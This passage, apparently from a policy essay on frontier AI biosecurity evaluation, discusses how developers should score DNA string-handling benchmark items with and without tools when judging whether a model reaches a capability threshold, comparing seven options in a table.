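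Ruling out a capability because a model failed exact-string questions without tools would be hard to reconcile with commitments some developers have already made. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 companies' policies, quotes OpenAI's as treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI also committed to reconsidering a model when its deployment conditions change significantly, for example through new features, and adding code execution would seem to qualify. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including suitable tools.

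Evaluators can't test constantly, so developers often leave a margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes setting a safety buffer in computing power or months, then looking for test results indicating that a model is still at least that far from the threshold. The company's earlier policy aimed to repeat its tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress, according to Ho and Berg. Such buffers suit gradual improvement, but a new tool can raise a model's score suddenly.

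The buffer could instead be set in points. In *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, software and planning raised one model's SeqQA2 score by 40 points and GPT-5.5's by about 8. If string items made up 30% of a test and the gains were similar, the total would rise by 12 points for the first model and about 2 for GPT-5.5. A buffer just large enough for GPT-5.5 would be far too small for the first model. The developer would have to run the test with tools to know which buffer it needed, and then it might as well use that result.

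A simpler safeguard is to have any result from a test without tools expire when the developer adds code execution, file access or a specialist program, or makes the model available to download. No developer appears to have published such a condition for string items. Results from tests with tools also need a review date. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding can change the threat while the model stays the same, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that an assessment may be out of date within months.

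### Seven ways to handle the items

A developer could treat string items in at least seven ways. The table's last column gives the closest published support for each. None of that support concerns string items in a capability threshold, so the middle columns are inferences.

| Option | What a poor score supports | What a good score supports | Closest published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the items | Nothing | Nothing | None found |
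| Keep them tools-off | Very little | Little, for pure string operations | Anthropic's practice in 2025 |
| Run them tools-on | Rule-out, if the tools match an attacker's | Little for string operations, more for designs | OpenAI's commitment on elicitation |
| Report both results | The same as tools-on | The same as tools-on | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Score method and result separately | Rule-out, if the method is wrong | Part of a case for rule-in | Bean and colleagues, on arithmetic |
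| Use them only for rule-in | Nothing | Part of a case for rule-in, for designs | Barnett and Thiergart, on tests in general |
| Replace them with end-to-end designs | Part of a case for rule-out | The strongest case for rule-in | Sivakumar and colleagues, on measuring planning |

**Dropping the items** makes sense when they test only string operations, which users can leave to software. But dropping every question that contains DNA would also remove tasks in which a model has to design something. A test should cover all the important parts of an ability, which Bean and colleagues call content validity. The developer would also have to set a new threshold, because 75% on the remaining questions doesn't mean the same as 75% on the original mix. It should choose which items to drop before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could remove the ones that gave inconvenient results.

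**Testing the items without tools** takes little effort and allows comparison with older models. It also shows what a novice would get by copying the model's answer without using any software. This is useful to know for a chat product that can't run code, but a poor score is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold, for the reasons above. The items are more useful for measuring research progress.

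Running these items with tools comes closer to the conditions an attacker would work in, but the tools are hard to choose. A capable model may fail because of software faults that a patient user could fix, while an incapable model may pass if the tools do nearly everything. The evaluator should therefore supply at least the tools the relevant attacker could obtain, check that they work, and record software failures separately from model failures.

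Reporting scores both with and without tools shows how much of a failure was due to string handling. If a model gets 40% without tools and 90% with them at the same reasoning setting, the tools recovered 50 of the 60 points the model had lost. An evaluator should examine the remaining 10. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results under other test conditions, and to say whether they fixed in advance what would prove their conclusion wrong. A developer with two scores could emphasise the lower one when discussing safety and the higher one when selling the model. To prevent this, it should state beforehand that the score with tools determines whether the model has reached the threshold.

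A test could **score the method separately from the result**. Bean and colleagues suggest this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning, because a model can reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake. The model would answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and the grading software would calculate the result. A DNA test could similarly ask for a list of operations, which a program would then carry out. A model that chose the plain complement for the student's primer would fail, while one that chose the reverse complement would pass even if it couldn't write the sequence itself.

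This approach is useful mainly for design tasks. A question that asks for a reverse complement already names the method, so almost every model would get the method right. The list of operations also needs a fixed format, which can create a new obstacle unrelated to biology. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks required specific output formats, and they recommend testing format-following separately and allowing retries.

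**Using the items only for rule-in** follows from the argument that success proves an ability but failure doesn't disprove one. It would prevent tokenization from causing a false rule-out. The option works only for items that require choices as well as accurate characters, because Biopython would score 100% on pure string operations and nobody thinks it needs weapons safeguards. The developer would also need other tests to support a rule-out.

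**Replacing these items with end-to-end design tasks** would test much more of what a user might need to do, such as choosing a method and checking the result. This would be unusual, as fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The available task sets are also small, and their results are imprecise. On the 15 tasks in BenchBench-Cloning that start from a scientific aim, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 44%. Sivakumar and colleagues have published the set's tasks, graders and reference solutions, so future models may have seen the answers in training, and a developer would need to keep some tasks private.

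The threshold would also have to specify the number of attempts. On the 50 protocol tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 19.0% on a single attempt and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 16.4%. With ten attempts, Sol solved 66% of the tasks at least once and Opus solved 58%. Which model looks more dangerous therefore depends on whether the expected user can recognise a correct design among several wrong ones.

Most of these options work better in combination. A developer could remove pure string operations from the threshold, run the remaining items with tools, and publish the tools-off scores separately. It could base a rule-out mainly on repeated failures in complete designs, and set conditions for when the rule-out expires. Success on those designs would be evidence for rule-in, alongside expert assessments and human trials. This combination is an inference from the calculations and the research on validity, and no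 developer has tested it. Under such a rule, miscounting the Gs and Cs in the fluorescent protein string would not bring a model closer to a rule-out. Leaving the stop signal in the student's label would count as a relevant failure if the model had Biopython and time to check the design.
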